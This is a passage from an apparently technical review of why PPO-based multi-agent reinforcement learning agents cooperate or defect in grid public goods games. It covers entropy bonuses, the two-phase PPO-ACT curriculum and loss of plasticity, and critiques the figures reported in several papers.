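A short calculation gives the threshold. Take a policy that cooperates with probability p whatever the situation. An agent's own choice adds r − 5 to its payoff when it cooperates and nothing when it defects, so on average it adds p(r − 5). A small increase in the log-odds of cooperating raises p by p(1 − p) times that increase. The agent's expected payoff for the round therefore changes with the log-odds at the rate

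p(1 − p)(r − 5)

At p = 0.5, this is −0.25 for r = 4, −0.025 for r = 4.9 and +0.025 for r = 5.1. The factor p(1 − p) is never negative and the formula doesn't include the other agents' behaviour, so whether PPO moves the policy towards cooperation or away from it depends only on r.

A longer horizon does not change the sign for such a policy, since nobody reacts to the agent's actions and its later rewards stay the same. This fits the tests by Yang and colleagues, who found that the entropy bonus was the only setting with a clear effect on plain MAPPO. If the agents were weighing future cooperation against an immediate loss, the discount factor should also have a large effect.

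Tang, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games*, derive the same condition for a single group of five, without a grid. At r = 3, contributing one unit changes a player's own payoff by 3/5 − 1 = −0.4, so learning lowers the probability of contributing. They also let each of the four other players fine a defector. A fine of 0.1 from each cancels the loss from contributing, and a larger fine gives contributing the higher payoff. In their simulations, full cooperation required a fine of 0.2 if punishing reduced the punisher's own payoff only slightly, and 0.3 otherwise.

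In other games, the gradient depends on what the other players do. *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a prisoner's dilemma on a grid, where the gain from defecting against a cooperator differs from the gain against a defector. The strength of the gradient therefore depends on how many neighbours cooperate, but it always favours defection if both gains are positive. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2021) derives gradients for a public goods game in which players may also choose not to take part. With fewer participants, each gets a larger share of the pool, so at r = 3 a contributor breaks even when only three of the five players take part.

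PPO reliably finds defection even at r = 4.9, where defecting earns only 0.1 more than cooperating, partly because 40,000 agents pool their experience. When they all choose by coin toss, chance distorts the measured difference between cooperators and defectors by only about 0.04, so even one round nearly always shows which action earns more. Adam, the optimiser in these papers, also rescales its steps, so a small but consistent gradient moves the weights almost as fast as a large one.

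Real networks can respond to their inputs, and near r = 5 a very weak response would be enough to make contributing worthwhile. At r = 4.9, an agent would recover its loss of 0.1 if its contribution raised each neighbour's chance of cooperating in the next round by about 1.3 percentage points, compared with 16 at r = 4. Plain PPO agents defect even at r = 4.9, so they either do not develop this response or get no credit for producing it in others.

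In *PPO-ACT*, Yang and colleagues instead think that agents defect because a randomly initialised network fails to discover cooperative strategies and gets trapped. But an untrained network that cooperates about half the time produces some 20,000 contributions in the first round, so the agents have plenty of experience with cooperating. They correctly learn from it that cooperating earns them less when r is below 5. In *TUC-PPO*, Yang and colleagues suggest that PPO amplifies small initial biases until all agents do the same thing. That may well describe the runs at r = 5, where payoffs favour neither action. But we would then expect at least a few cooperative runs below r = 5, and there are none.

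### Why a shared network does not help

One might expect parameter sharing to lead to cooperation, because an update towards cooperation changes the whole population at once and everyone would gain from it. When all agents have the same p, each agent's expected payoff is p(5r − 5), which grows with p at any r above 1.

PPO credits each action only with the payoff of the agent that took it. Suppose agent A contributes at r = 4 and its neighbour B earns 1.6 more as a result. The update credits this 1.6 to whatever B did in that round. B chose independently of A, so if both contribute with the same fixed probability, B is no more likely to have contributed when A did. Over many agents, the benefits to others therefore cancel out, and only the effect of each action on the agent's own payoff remains. The average over the population is again p(1 − p)(r − 5).

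If each agent's reward were the population's total payoff, the last factor would be 5r − 5 instead of r − 5. At r = 4 and p = 0.5, the slope would change from −0.25 to +3.75 with the same network and grid.

Terry, Grammel and colleagues (2020), in *Parameter Sharing For Heterogeneous Agents in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, likewise treat agents with shared parameters as independent learners. They point out that such agents cannot learn different policies unless the network's input also identifies the agent. The grid agents receive neither an identifying label nor their position.

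### Critics that see more, and no critic at all

In MAPPO (multi-agent PPO), the actor still receives three numbers per agent, but the critic receives the entire grid as a list of 40,000 zeros and ones. The agents need this central critic only during training. Yang and colleagues argue that it captures how the agents' payoffs depend on one another, and they credit it with the smaller variation between runs.

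In the formula as written, the central critic outputs one value for the whole grid. All agents in a given round therefore compare their rewards with the same prediction, and one agent's choice hardly changes it because it covers 40,000 agents. The update distinguishes cooperators from defectors mostly by the payoff each has just received. MAPPO has the same threshold as PPO, as one would expect from this.

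The smaller variation is harder to explain. *Contrasting Centralized and Decentralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proves that, once the critics have finished learning, a central critic makes the policy gradient at least as noisy as a local one does. A local critic's estimate is the average of the central critic's estimates over everything the agent cannot see, such as the other agents' actions, and this averaging removes noise. *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) extends this result to agents that act on their own histories.

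These theorems concern noise during training with converged critics, while the table above shows differences between finished runs. Both findings can be true, but a wider view does not by itself make learning steadier. The steadier learning could come from the separate networks instead. MAPPO's critic has its own layers, so its errors cannot disturb the policy as they can in the PPO network. Giving PPO a separate local critic would show whether separating the networks is enough.

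The local mean-field variant, LMFPPO, adds a fourth input, the average action of an agent's four neighbours. This gives the network no new information, because it is the number of cooperating neighbours, which the network already receives, divided by four. *LMFPPO-UBP* attributes LMFPPO's higher average at r = 5 to local perception, but the two intervals overlap.

A method without any critic shows the same switch. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced for training language models, tries several actions and scores each against the average of the set. In *GRPO-GCC*, Yang and colleagues sample eight candidate actions per agent and compute

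A = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

If the other agents' actions stay fixed, the candidates' rewards can differ only by r − 5. With four cooperating and four defecting candidates at r = 4, cooperating scores −1 and defecting scores +1. The scores are the same at r = 4.9, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the difference and leaves only its sign.

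Plain GRPO ended with 0% cooperation below r = 5, about 60% at r = 5 and 100% above it. Changing the number of candidates, the number of updates per round or the penalty on large policy changes mattered only at r = 5. The paper's table of confidence intervals conflicts with its text. At r = 4.9, for example, the table gives 35–81% cooperation, while the text describes almost none. The text matches the other papers and the calculation.

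### Cooperation from a larger entropy bonus

Plain agents sometimes cooperate below r = 5 if the entropy bonus is large enough. Yang and colleagues trained MAPPO with six values of ρ from 0 to 0.5. Cooperation appeared below r = 5 once ρ exceeded 0.01, and it began at lower r as ρ increased. Above r = 5, a large bonus kept the population from settling on full cooperation. LMFPPO behaved similarly in *LMFPPO-UBP*, where cooperation began at r = 4.6 with ρ = 0.05 and at r = 4.5 with ρ = 0.1.

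Yang and colleagues think that a larger bonus produces more cooperative actions early in training, which help the policy escape from defection. Cooperation that comes from the bonus can also be plain randomness, however. The bonus pulls the log-odds towards zero, where both actions are equally likely, and it pulls harder the further away they are. For a policy that ignores its situation, the payoffs and the bonus balance when

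log-odds of cooperating = (r − 5) / ρ

The resulting cooperation rates are:

| r | ρ = 0.01 | ρ = 0.05 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 12% |
| 4.5 | 0% | 0% | 1% | 27% |
| 4.9 | 0% | 12% | 27% | 45% |
| 5.0 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 5.1 | 100% | 88% | 73% | 55% |
| 5.5 | 100% | 100% | 99% | 73% |

This reproduces the pattern in both tests without any agent learning that cooperation earns more. With a larger bonus, cooperation appears at lower values of r but is less common at higher ones. *Evolutionary game theory using agent-based methods* (2014) describes a similar pattern in evolving populations, where the change from defection to cooperation is gradual and its shape depends on the mutation rate. Yang and colleagues themselves compare the bonus to mutation.

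At ρ = 0.05 and r = 4.6, the formula gives practically no cooperation, but LMFPPO had some. PPO programs often divide the advantages by their standard deviation, and near p = 0.5 this would make the bonus nearly three times as strong relative to the payoffs, which could explain part of the gap. The networks may also have learned to respond to their neighbours, which the formula leaves out.

The level of cooperation can help show whether it is random. Below r = 5, payoffs and the bonus together never produce more than 50% cooperation, so a stable majority of cooperators would need another explanation. A more direct test would be to continue training without the bonus, or to have every agent take its more probable action instead of drawing at random. Random cooperation would disappear in both cases.

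Even random cooperation benefits the population. At r = 4.5 and ρ = 0.5, agents that cooperate 27% of the time earn about 4.7 per round on average, compared with 0 when all agents defect. But each agent would earn more by contributing less often, and only the bonus keeps them from learning to do so.

At exactly r = 5, the payoffs favor neither cooperation nor defection, and small differences in training can decide the outcome. LMFPPO reached full cooperation there with ρ = 0.01 and full defection with ρ = 0.001. *LMFPPO-UBP* attributes the difference to moderate exploration helping agents escape a poor local optimum. But in another test in the same paper, LMFPPO with ρ = 0.01 averaged only 17.81% cooperation at r = 5. Because the results vary this much, the first comparison is weak evidence about how much exploration is best.

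### No lasting clusters

Imitating cooperators survive below r = 5 through network reciprocity, which depends on clusters. Policy-gradient agents do not seem to form these clusters. In *MAPPO-LCR*, Yang and colleagues started some runs with defectors in the upper half of the grid and cooperators in the lower half. The boundary soon dissolved, and cooperators and defectors stayed evenly mixed until one action took over. At r = 4.1, an early snapshot even showed more cooperators in the upper half than in the lower half. This would happen if the untrained network, by chance, favoured cooperation in areas with few cooperators.

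These runs included an extra reward for having cooperators nearby, which, if anything, should have encouraged clusters. Yang and colleagues attribute the mixing to this reward and the central critic, which they think spread the same signals across the grid. The way the agents choose actions is probably enough to explain the mixing. An imitator copies a neighbour's action, so adjacent agents tend to become alike. Policy-gradient agents in the same situation have the same action probabilities wherever they are on the grid, and each draws its action independently. When contributing is rewarded in one part of the grid, the update changes the behaviour of agents everywhere.

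Other descriptions conflict with this. The conclusion of *PPO-ACT* describes tight clusters of cooperators surrounded by defectors, but the same paper reports that runs end almost exclusively in full cooperation or full defection, neither of which leaves any clusters. In *GRPO-GCC*, defectors did form compact groups at r = 3.6, but that paper uses a modified reward that weakens the incentive to cooperate when cooperation is widespread. Yang and colleagues call these groups unusual for reinforcement learning.

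Snapshots can also mislead, since random patterns contain clumps too. If 60% of agents cooperate and all choose independently, 52% of adjacent pairs will make the same choice by chance. Counting the matching pairs would show whether the agents cluster more than that. These agents could form clusters, because one of their inputs is the number of cooperating neighbours, and a network could use it to cooperate mainly beside other cooperators.

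Without clusters, the grid still determines who receives each contribution, but it no longer protects cooperators by giving them more contributions than defectors. Plain PPO therefore switches from defection to cooperation at r = 5, the group size. *Evolutionary Games defined at the Network Mesoscale* (2010) gives the same threshold for fully mixed populations, where agents have no fixed neighbours.

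## Training on an easier game first: the two-phase curriculum

Plain PPO agents defect at r = 4, however long they train. In *PPO-ACT*, Yang and colleagues first train the same kind of network at r = 5, where an agent loses nothing on balance by contributing, and then lower r and continue training. Most populations trained this way cooperate at r = 4, and many do at r = 3, where neither plain PPO nor imitation sustains any cooperation. However, about one run in five at r = 4 ends with every agent defecting.

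### From easy examples to easier games

A curriculum in machine learning is a planned order of training, usually from easy to hard. Animal trainers call a similar method shaping. In 1993 the cognitive scientist Jeffrey Elman trained a neural network on a simple grammar and concluded that it succeeded because it started small, though Rohde and Plaut later cast serious doubt on this. Bengio, Louradour and colleagues revisited the question with several other tasks in *Curriculum Learning* (2009), which gave the method its name.

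One of their experiments has the same two-step structure as PPO-ACT. Bengio and colleagues trained a network to sort small grey images into rectangles, ellipses and triangles. It trained first on squares, circles and equilateral triangles, which vary less, and then on the full range of shapes. They varied the timing of the switch and repeated each version from 20 random starting networks. The network made the fewest errors when it spent half of the maximum training time on the easy shapes.

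In one control, a network trained on both sets mixed together did worse than the one trained with the curriculum, so the extra images alone did not explain the benefit. In another, a network trained only on the easy shapes did badly on the full range.

Bengio and colleagues suggest that a curriculum works like a continuation method in mathematics. Some problems have many solutions that no small change can improve. Most of these solutions are poor, and a learner that starts at random may get stuck in one. A continuation method first solves a smoothed version of the problem with fewer such solutions, then gradually restores the detail, so the learner is already close to a good solution when it reaches the real problem.

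In reinforcement learning, a curriculum is usually a sequence of tasks. Narvekar, Peng and colleagues (2020), in *Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains*, give the example of a chess course for children that begins with only pawns on a 5 × 5 board. An agent can carry over its policy, its value estimates or both from one task to the next. Researchers compare it with an agent trained only on the final task. They may compare how well the two agents perform at the start of that task (the "jumpstart") or at the end. Training on an unsuitable task can make the agent perform worse, which is known as negative transfer.

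PPO-ACT uses one of the simplest kinds of curriculum that Narvekar and colleagues describe. The agents' actions and observations stay the same, and only the rewards and the starting state change. Yang and colleagues chose the two tasks and their order in advance.

The two-phase curriculum starts at r = 5, where the payoffs no longer favour defection but do not favour cooperation either. Most curricula instead start with tasks that are easy because they reward learners more often. *MEAL* (2025) suggests that these early successes prepare cooperating agents for harder tasks. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning from Easy to Hard Tasks Improves LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that such tasks help learning start but that too much time on them holds it back later.

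The final task also rewards different behaviour. Learning to recognise squares helps a network recognise rectangles, but a network that has learned to cooperate at r = 5 enters a game in which each agent would gain by defecting, although all of them would lose if everyone did. Whether the transfer is helpful or harmful therefore depends on whether it is judged by a single agent's incentive or by the population's payoff.

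### An adversary that does not learn

The "ACT" in PPO-ACT stands for adversarial curriculum transfer. In machine learning, "adversarial" often refers to training against an opponent that also learns. In *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (2020), for example, an adversary learns to create environments in which its ally can outperform a second agent. As the second agent gets better at the simple environments, the adversary has to create more complex ones, so the curriculum adapts to what the agent can do. Competing teams can have the same effect on each other. Narvekar and colleagues describe a game of hide-and-seek in which each team had to learn a counter-strategy whenever the other found a successful one.

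PPO-ACT has no such opponent. It makes the game harder by lowering r and resetting the grid to a pattern with many defectors. Neither change depends on what the agents do, and r stays fixed for the rest of the run after the switch.

Of the two changes, only the lower r has a lasting effect. The reset pattern is just the trained network's first input, and an agent marked as a defector may cooperate one round later.

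### The two phases

Phase 1 begins with an untrained network and runs for 1,000 rounds at r = 5. The program then lowers r, resets the agents' actions and keeps all the weights of the actor and the critic. Phase 2 continues to train this network for 9,000 rounds. The main changes are:

| Setting | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Enhancement factor r | 5 | lower value, by default 4 |
| Rounds | 1,000 | 9,000 |
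| Discount factor γ | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| Entropy weight ρ | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| Agents' last actions | starting pattern | reset to a starting pattern |
| Network | untrained | carried over from phase 1 |

The entropy bonus is a tenth as strong in phase 2 as in phase 1, which makes it easier for the network to keep a policy it has already learned.

The network does not observe r, so in the first round of phase 2 it acts as it would have on the same grid at r = 5. After that, the new payoffs begin to change its weights.

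Yang and colleagues give the default learning rate as 0.01 in their table of settings and their summary of the tests, but select 0.001 in their discussion of the learning rate. The choice matters because they found that full cooperation required a higher r at learning rates above or below 0.001. They also recommend two discount factors, 0.99 in the discussion and 0.96 in the summary. Anyone reproducing the results would have to try both values of each setting.

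Yang and colleagues changed the settings only in phase 2 of these tests. They attribute the poor results at low learning rates to slow convergence, but these results make more sense if some networks had not finished learning to cooperate in phase 1. If a network already cooperates everywhere when phase 2 begins, slower learning should help to preserve its policy. The paper reports incomplete learning in the half-and-half runs, where 1,000 rounds were too few for the network to learn unconditional cooperation.

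A larger entropy bonus in phase 2 made full cooperation harder to reach in PPO-ACT, although in plain MAPPO a larger bonus let some cooperation appear at lower values of r. This difference would make sense if the population enters phase 2 already inclined to cooperate, since random choice then adds defectors. The weight δ on the critic's error worked best at 0.5. With smaller or larger values, agents needed a higher r to cooperate.

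### Three starting patterns

Yang and colleagues tested PPO-ACT with each of the usual starting patterns. The percentages in this table are the shares of agents that cooperated after the reset.

| Pattern after the reset | r in phase 2 | First round | Later rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half defectors, half cooperators | 4.0 | 96.3% | 100% from the second round |
| Half defectors, half cooperators | 3.0 | 96.3% | 100% in rounds 2 to 5, 0% by round 27 |
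| Each action with probability 0.5 | 4.0 | 100% | 100% |
| All defectors | 4.8 | about 50% | 100% within 10 rounds |

The two half-and-half runs have the same cooperation rate in the first round, although r is 4 in one and 3 in the other. This is consistent with the network not observing r. The 96.3% rate therefore measures what the network learned in phase 1, not how well it handles a lower r.

It also shows how little the network depended on cooperative neighbours. On a half-and-half grid of 200 rows, the agents in 98 rows (49% of all agents) start as defectors with only defecting neighbours. Even if every other agent cooperated, at least 92% of these must have switched to cooperation for the overall rate to reach 96.3%.

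The random start covers more situations. Among the 40,000 agents, about 2,500 would have four neighbours who had all defected, and about half of these agents would be defectors themselves. All of them cooperated in the next round. In this run the network had reached full cooperation about halfway through phase 1, after a period of fluctuating cooperation. By the time of the reset it cooperated almost regardless of what the neighbours had done, at least when half of the population was cooperating.

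In *PORTAL*, Wu, Hao and colleagues measure a new task's difficulty by the reward the current policy earns on it before any further training. By this measure, both runs at r = 4 were easy at first for the policy that PPO-ACT carries over. With 96.3% of agents cooperating at r = 4, the average payoff is about 14.4, compared with 15 under full cooperation. An untrained network that cooperates half the time would earn 7.5. Continued training is harder because it gives every agent a reason to contribute less.

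This can fail even after the whole population has cooperated. In the run at r = 3, all agents cooperated from the second to the fifth round, but the cooperation rate then fluctuated until everyone was defecting. At r = 3, an agent loses 2 units each time it cooperates, twice as much as at r = 4.

In the all-defector run, every agent starts phase 2 in the same situation, because it and every other agent on the grid have just defected. A first-round cooperation rate of about 50% therefore means that the network had about a one-half probability of cooperating in that situation. Yang and colleagues attribute this to knowledge the network retained from phase 1, but an untrained network would typically cooperate at about the same rate.

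The knowledge from phase 1 probably matters more in the second round. By then, half of the agents cooperate in a random pattern. This is close to the random start, from which another PPO-ACT network moved straight to full cooperation. A network trained only at r = 4.8 would produce a similar pattern in the first round and then learn to defect.

This run is also a milder test than the others, because cooperating lowers an agent's payoff by 0.2 units at r = 4.8, compared with 1 unit at r = 4. The run shows that the network can leave a grid that would trap imitators, but not that it can do so at r = 4.

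### Fifty runs at each value of r

A single run can succeed or fail by chance, so the repeated runs are better evidence. Yang and colleagues report that PPO-ACT runs almost always end with everyone cooperating or everyone defecting. An average cooperation rate of 78% therefore means that about 78% of runs ended in full cooperation, not that 78% of agents cooperated in a typical run.

They give 95% confidence intervals for the average. With 50 runs that all end at 0% or 100%, each interval corresponds to a particular number of cooperative runs. The last column is the success rate multiplied by the payoff each agent earns under full cooperation.

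| r | 95% interval for cooperation | Cooperative runs out of 50 | Average payoff per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 48–76% | 31 | 6.2 |
| 3.2 | 26–54% | 20 | 4.4 |
| 4.0 | 66–90% | 39 | 11.7 |

This is a clear improvement over plain PPO, which ends in full defection at all three values. The curriculum's two phases total 10,000 rounds, the same as the comparison runs, so it gets no extra training time. Imitation under the Fermi rule keeps about 57% of agents cooperating at r = 4, for an average payoff of about 8.6. PPO-ACT does better on average, but imitation avoids the runs in which everyone earns nothing.

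Yang and colleagues describe PPO-ACT as converging to stable cooperation at r = 4. That is accurate for the run they show, where all agents cooperate from the second round of phase 2 onwards, but not for the method as a whole, because 11 of the 50 runs ended in full defection. The confidence interval for the true failure rate is 10% to 34%.

The runs chosen as illustrations also make r look more decisive than it is. At r = 3, 31 of 50 runs ended in full cooperation, only eight fewer than at r = 4. A gap at least that large would occur about one time in ten if r made no difference. The illustrated runs suggest a threshold between the two values because the run at r = 4 succeeds and the run at r = 3 collapses within 27 rounds.

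The result at r = 3.2 is stranger because only 20 runs succeeded, compared with 31 at r = 3, even though an agent gives up slightly less payoff by cooperating. Chance would seldom produce such a gap between two values picked in advance, but it is more likely to do so if the pair was picked for being the largest reversal in a longer table. No simple threshold fits all three results. At r = 3, more than half but not all of the runs cooperate, so a cooperation threshold would have to describe how often training succeeds.

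The final cooperation rate also doesn't show whether a failed run went wrong in phase 1 or phase 2. Some networks may already be defecting at the end of phase 1. This is plausible at r = 5, where plain PPO reached full cooperation in only 26 of 50 runs in *TUC-PPO*, although with different settings. Other networks may learn to cooperate and then stop in phase 2, like the one in the illustrated run at r = 3. If most failures happened in phase 1, the success rate would depend only weakly on the value of r in phase 2, which is roughly what the table shows. The cooperation rates at round 1,000 would show when the runs failed.

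Running phase 1 at r = 5.1 or above, where plain PPO consistently reaches full cooperation, might also make the method more reliable, because more networks would enter phase 2 with a cooperative policy. Any remaining failures would be easier to attribute to the lower payoffs in phase 2.

PPO-ACT changes r, γ and ρ at the same time, so a control that keeps r at 4 throughout and changes only γ and ρ after 1,000 rounds would help to explain what the curriculum contributes. The tests of plain MAPPO suggest that the population in this control would defect, since an entropy weight of 0.01 was not enough to produce cooperation below r = 5.

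The other control would freeze the network after phase 1 and let it play at r = 4 without further training. Bengio and colleagues ran a similar control by training a network only on easy shapes, and that network did badly. A frozen PPO-ACT network could do better than one trained through phase 2, because it could not learn to defect from the lower payoffs. If so, phase 2 would mainly test how well cooperation withstands more training.

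The order of training may not be essential either. *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity* (2026) found that, on reasoning tasks, a uniform mixture did better overall than either an easy-to-hard or a hard-to-easy order. The equivalent in the grid game would be to switch between r = 5 and r = 4 throughout training, which would test whether the agents need to learn cooperation before they meet the lower payoffs.

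### A punishment result without punishment

The model in *PPO-ACT* has no punishment, although Yang and colleagues write in the abstract that their framework validates the hypothesis that punishment promotes cooperation. Agents can only contribute or not contribute. They cannot fine a defector or exclude it from a group, and the program doesn't reduce a defector's payoff either. Yang and colleagues later added punishment to the same game in *LMFPPO-UBP*, which makes that method a better test of the hypothesis.

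The lower r in phase 2 reduces cooperators' payoffs more than defectors', so it is not a substitute for punishment. When r falls from 5 to 4, the payoff of an agent in a fully cooperative population falls from 20 to 15, while that of a lone defector in the same population falls from 20 to 16. Defecting therefore becomes more attractive relative to cooperating, whereas a fine would make it less attractive.

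The experiments at r = 4 provide little sign that agents stopped contributing when their neighbours defected, a response that could count as punishment. After the half-and-half reset, at least 92% of the agents that had only defecting neighbours cooperated, and after the random reset all of them did.

### Stable regions in a uniform population

Yang and colleagues also conclude that cooperators and defectors settle into stable, separate regions, which they think explains network reciprocity. A population that ends in full cooperation or full defection has no such regions.

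Their evidence is a set of small sections of the grid at r = 4, with each agent's payoff printed on its cell. They say the pattern formed after 1,000 rounds. But in their main run at r = 4, everyone cooperates from the second round of phase 2, so a snapshot taken after the population had settled would contain no defectors.

The payoffs are also evidence against stable regions. The highest-earning defectors receive 19.2, which is possible only if all twelve agents that share a group with them cooperate, so these defectors are isolated in a cooperative area. They could have defected in that round by chance, because the network still gave defection a small probability. A defector at a straight edge between a large area of cooperators and a large area of defectors would earn much less.

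There is a further problem with the numbers. The cooperators in the middle of a cluster receive 18.0, and cooperators near the edge lose 2.4 for each adjacent defector. Under the standard rules at r = 4, the three figures should be different:

| Payoff at r = 4 | Standard rules | In *PPO-ACT* | If the agent's own group counts twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperator among cooperators | 15 | 18.0 | 6 × 3 = 18 |
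| Lone defector among cooperators | 16 | 19.2 | 6 × 3.2 = 19.2 |
| Cooperator's loss per adjacent defector | 1.6 | 2.4 | 3 × 0.8 = 2.4 |

All three published figures match a program that adds the payoff from an agent's own group twice. If the agents also trained on these payoffs, switching from defecting to cooperating would change an agent's payoff by 1.2 × (r − 5) instead of r − 5. At r = 4, the agent would lose 1.2 instead of 1. Switching to cooperation would still lower its payoff at every r below 5, so the double counting cannot explain why PPO-ACT agents cooperate at those values.

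Yang and colleagues then describe agents that learn to use space, with cooperators reducing their exposure at the edges and defectors adjusting their positions to stay close to cooperators. But agents in this model never move, and the networks in the half-and-half and random experiments cooperated almost everywhere, not mainly beside other cooperators.

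## Why cooperation survives when the payoff is lowered

At r = 4, an agent in a fully cooperative population earns 15 units a round but could earn 16 by defecting. Under plain PPO, the whole population defects within ten rounds at this setting, but 39 of 50 PPO-ACT populations were still cooperating after 9,000 rounds. Yang and colleagues think this is because phase 1 biases the networks towards cooperation. This doesn't explain why the bias lasts when every further round of training rewards defection.

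Cooperation could survive the lower payoff for at least four reasons. The policy may cooperate so consistently that it hardly learns from defection any more. Agents may have learned to answer defection with defection. Chance may have decided the outcome in phase 1, or the critic may still predict rewards as if r were 5. Yang and colleagues did not test these explanations against each other, so each is mainly an inference from their settings and cooperation rates.

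### A policy that hardly ever defects

Payoffs change the log-odds of cooperating at a rate proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability of cooperating. This factor is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and about 0.001 at p = 0.999. The same payoff advantage for defecting therefore lowers the log-odds about 250 times more slowly in a policy that almost always cooperates than in one that cooperates half the time.

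The table shows how long a simple learner would take to fall to p = 0.5 at r = 4 if its log-odds changed by exactly p(1 − p)(r − 5) each round. Starting from log-odds x, it would take about 2x + e^x rounds.

| Starting p | Expected defectors among 40,000 agents | p(1 − p) | Rounds until p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4,000 | 0.09 | 13 |
| 0.99 | 400 | 0.0099 | 108 |
| 0.999 | 40 | 0.001 | about 1,000 |
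| 0.9999 | 4 | 0.0001 | about 10,000 |
| 0.99999 | 0.4 | 0.00001 | about 100,000 |

Each additional nine in the probability of cooperating makes the policy last about ten times as long. At 0.9999 or higher, cooperation would outlast phase 2 even though every update favours defection on average. At 0.99999, two rounds out of three have no defectors, so the updates from those rounds include no payoff from defecting.

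This slowness is a known weakness of softmax policies, which turn scores into probabilities in this way. In *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, Li, Wei and colleagues (2021) proved that such a learner can need exponentially many steps to get near the best policy, even when it knows the gradient exactly. Their proof concerns specially constructed decision problems, not games with many learners. They think the method may need a modified update rule or a regularising term, and the entropy bonus in PPO is one such term.

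PPO-ACT learns somewhat differently from the simple learner because its optimizer, Adam, rescales each gradient by a running average of its recent size. The output layer has 64 weights for each action, and each weight can change by about the learning rate per round. If the units feeding into these weights have an average activation of 0.5, the log-odds could fall by about 0.06 per round at a learning rate of 0.001. That would take p from 0.999 to 0.5 in roughly 110 rounds, or 11 at a learning rate of 0.01.

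Adam's averages can also delay this. With the usual setting, old values in the average of squared gradients lose only 0.1% of their weight per round. If gradients become 250 times smaller as the policy settles, the old, larger ones would dominate the average for about 11,000 rounds, which is longer than all of phase 2. Whether the program keeps or resets Adam's averages when r changes therefore matters a great deal.

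In the illustrated run at r = 3, cooperation collapsed within 27 rounds, so the network can still learn after phase 1. The simple learner would have needed about 500 rounds to bring p from 0.999 down to 0.5 at this r. Either the network's policy was less consistent than p = 0.999, or Adam sped up the change. The 100% cooperation rate shortly before the collapse is consistent with both explanations, because four defectors among 40,000 agents would still round to 100%.

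### Why more exploration hurts

Yang and colleagues think a larger entropy bonus in phase 2 makes full cooperation harder to reach because exploration disrupts the strategies from phase 1. This disruption would be easy to understand if the policy were nearly fixed.

PPO calculates the entropy bonus from the action probabilities, not from the actions agents took, so the bonus pulls the probability of cooperating, p, away from 1 even in rounds without defectors. At p = 0.999 and r = 4, the default weight of 0.001 makes this pull 0.7% as strong as that of the payoffs, while a weight of 0.1 makes it 69% as strong. The payoffs push in the same direction, so the bonus mainly needs to keep some defectors appearing. Because defectors earn more, the rest of the population then learns to defect.

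Reciprocating agents would also do worse with more exploration, because they would respond to random defections by defecting themselves. But the result does count against the idea that phase 1 alone decides what happens, since Yang and colleagues varied only the phase 2 settings in these tests.

### Networks that lose the ability to learn

After long training, a network may also respond poorly to the gradients it does receive, which researchers call loss of plasticity. *Maintaining Plasticity in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an experiment in which standard PPO trained an ant-like agent on ground with changing friction. The agent adjusted its gait at first but became worse at adjusting as training continued.

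One possible cause is that parts of the network become inactive. *Silent Neuron Theory and Plasticity Preservation for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) examined PPO in video streaming, where available bandwidth keeps changing. More and more neurons in both the policy and the critic became inactive, and most did not recover. According to the paper, a neuron stops learning only if both its output and its gradient are zero. PPO-ACT's hidden units can fail in the same way because they output zero whenever their input is negative.

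The r = 3 run makes this an unlikely explanation for the first rounds of phase 2, since that network learned to defect soon after phase 1 ended. Nor is PPO-ACT an extreme case. According to *Plasticine* (2025), a benchmark for such problems, loss of plasticity becomes more severe the more the environment changes, and PPO-ACT lowers r only once. (The behaviour of the other agents changes too, but in a population that has settled on cooperation it changes very little.)

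Theoretical work gives mixed support. *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-stationarity* (2026) derives gradients that shrink roughly in inverse proportion to the length of training, which could help a cooperative policy last. However, its proposed remedy is for methods that train on stored past experience, while PPO trains on fresh rounds. Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, study PPO itself, but with continuous actions drawn from a bell curve. They prove that the policy's gradients grow as the curve narrows and the policy becomes less random, and they think the resulting instability contributes to loss of plasticity. Their mechanism does not apply to the grid, because with a choice between two actions, gradients shrink as the policy becomes less random.

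Grieco and colleagues also cite earlier work in which a stronger entropy bonus helped networks adapt to a changed task. This is useful in most applications, but in PPO-ACT, adapting to r = 4 would mean learning to defect. A stronger bonus would therefore make cooperation harder to keep, as Yang and colleagues observed.

The falling learning rate might be a simpler reason why cooperation lasts. PPO-ACT halves the rate every 1,000 rounds, so in the last 1,000 rounds it is 1/256 of what it was at the start of phase 2. The 9,000 rounds of phase 2 are equivalent to about 2,000 rounds at the starting rate, and three quarters of that learning takes place in the first 2,000 rounds. If a population is still cooperating by then, later updates are too small to change it much. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) links loss of plasticity to a falling effective learning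 rate and reports that raising the rate again can restore learning. Raising the rate in PPO-ACT could show whether cooperation at r = 4 is stable or lasts only because learning has slowed.

### Whether the agents reciprocate

Cooperation could also last because agents no longer gain by defecting once others respond to it. At r = 4 and γ = 0.96, the gain disappears if each of the four neighbours has a probability above about 0.16 of retaliating by defecting in the next round.

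At a lower r, agents gain more by defecting and lose less when a neighbour retaliates, so the response has to be stronger:

| r | Gain from defecting once | Loss per retaliating neighbour | Retaliation probability needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.8 | 0.2 | 1.92 | 0.03 |
| 4.0 | 1.0 | 1.60 | 0.16 |
| 3.2 | 1.8 | 1.28 | 0.37 |
| 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.20 | 0.43 |

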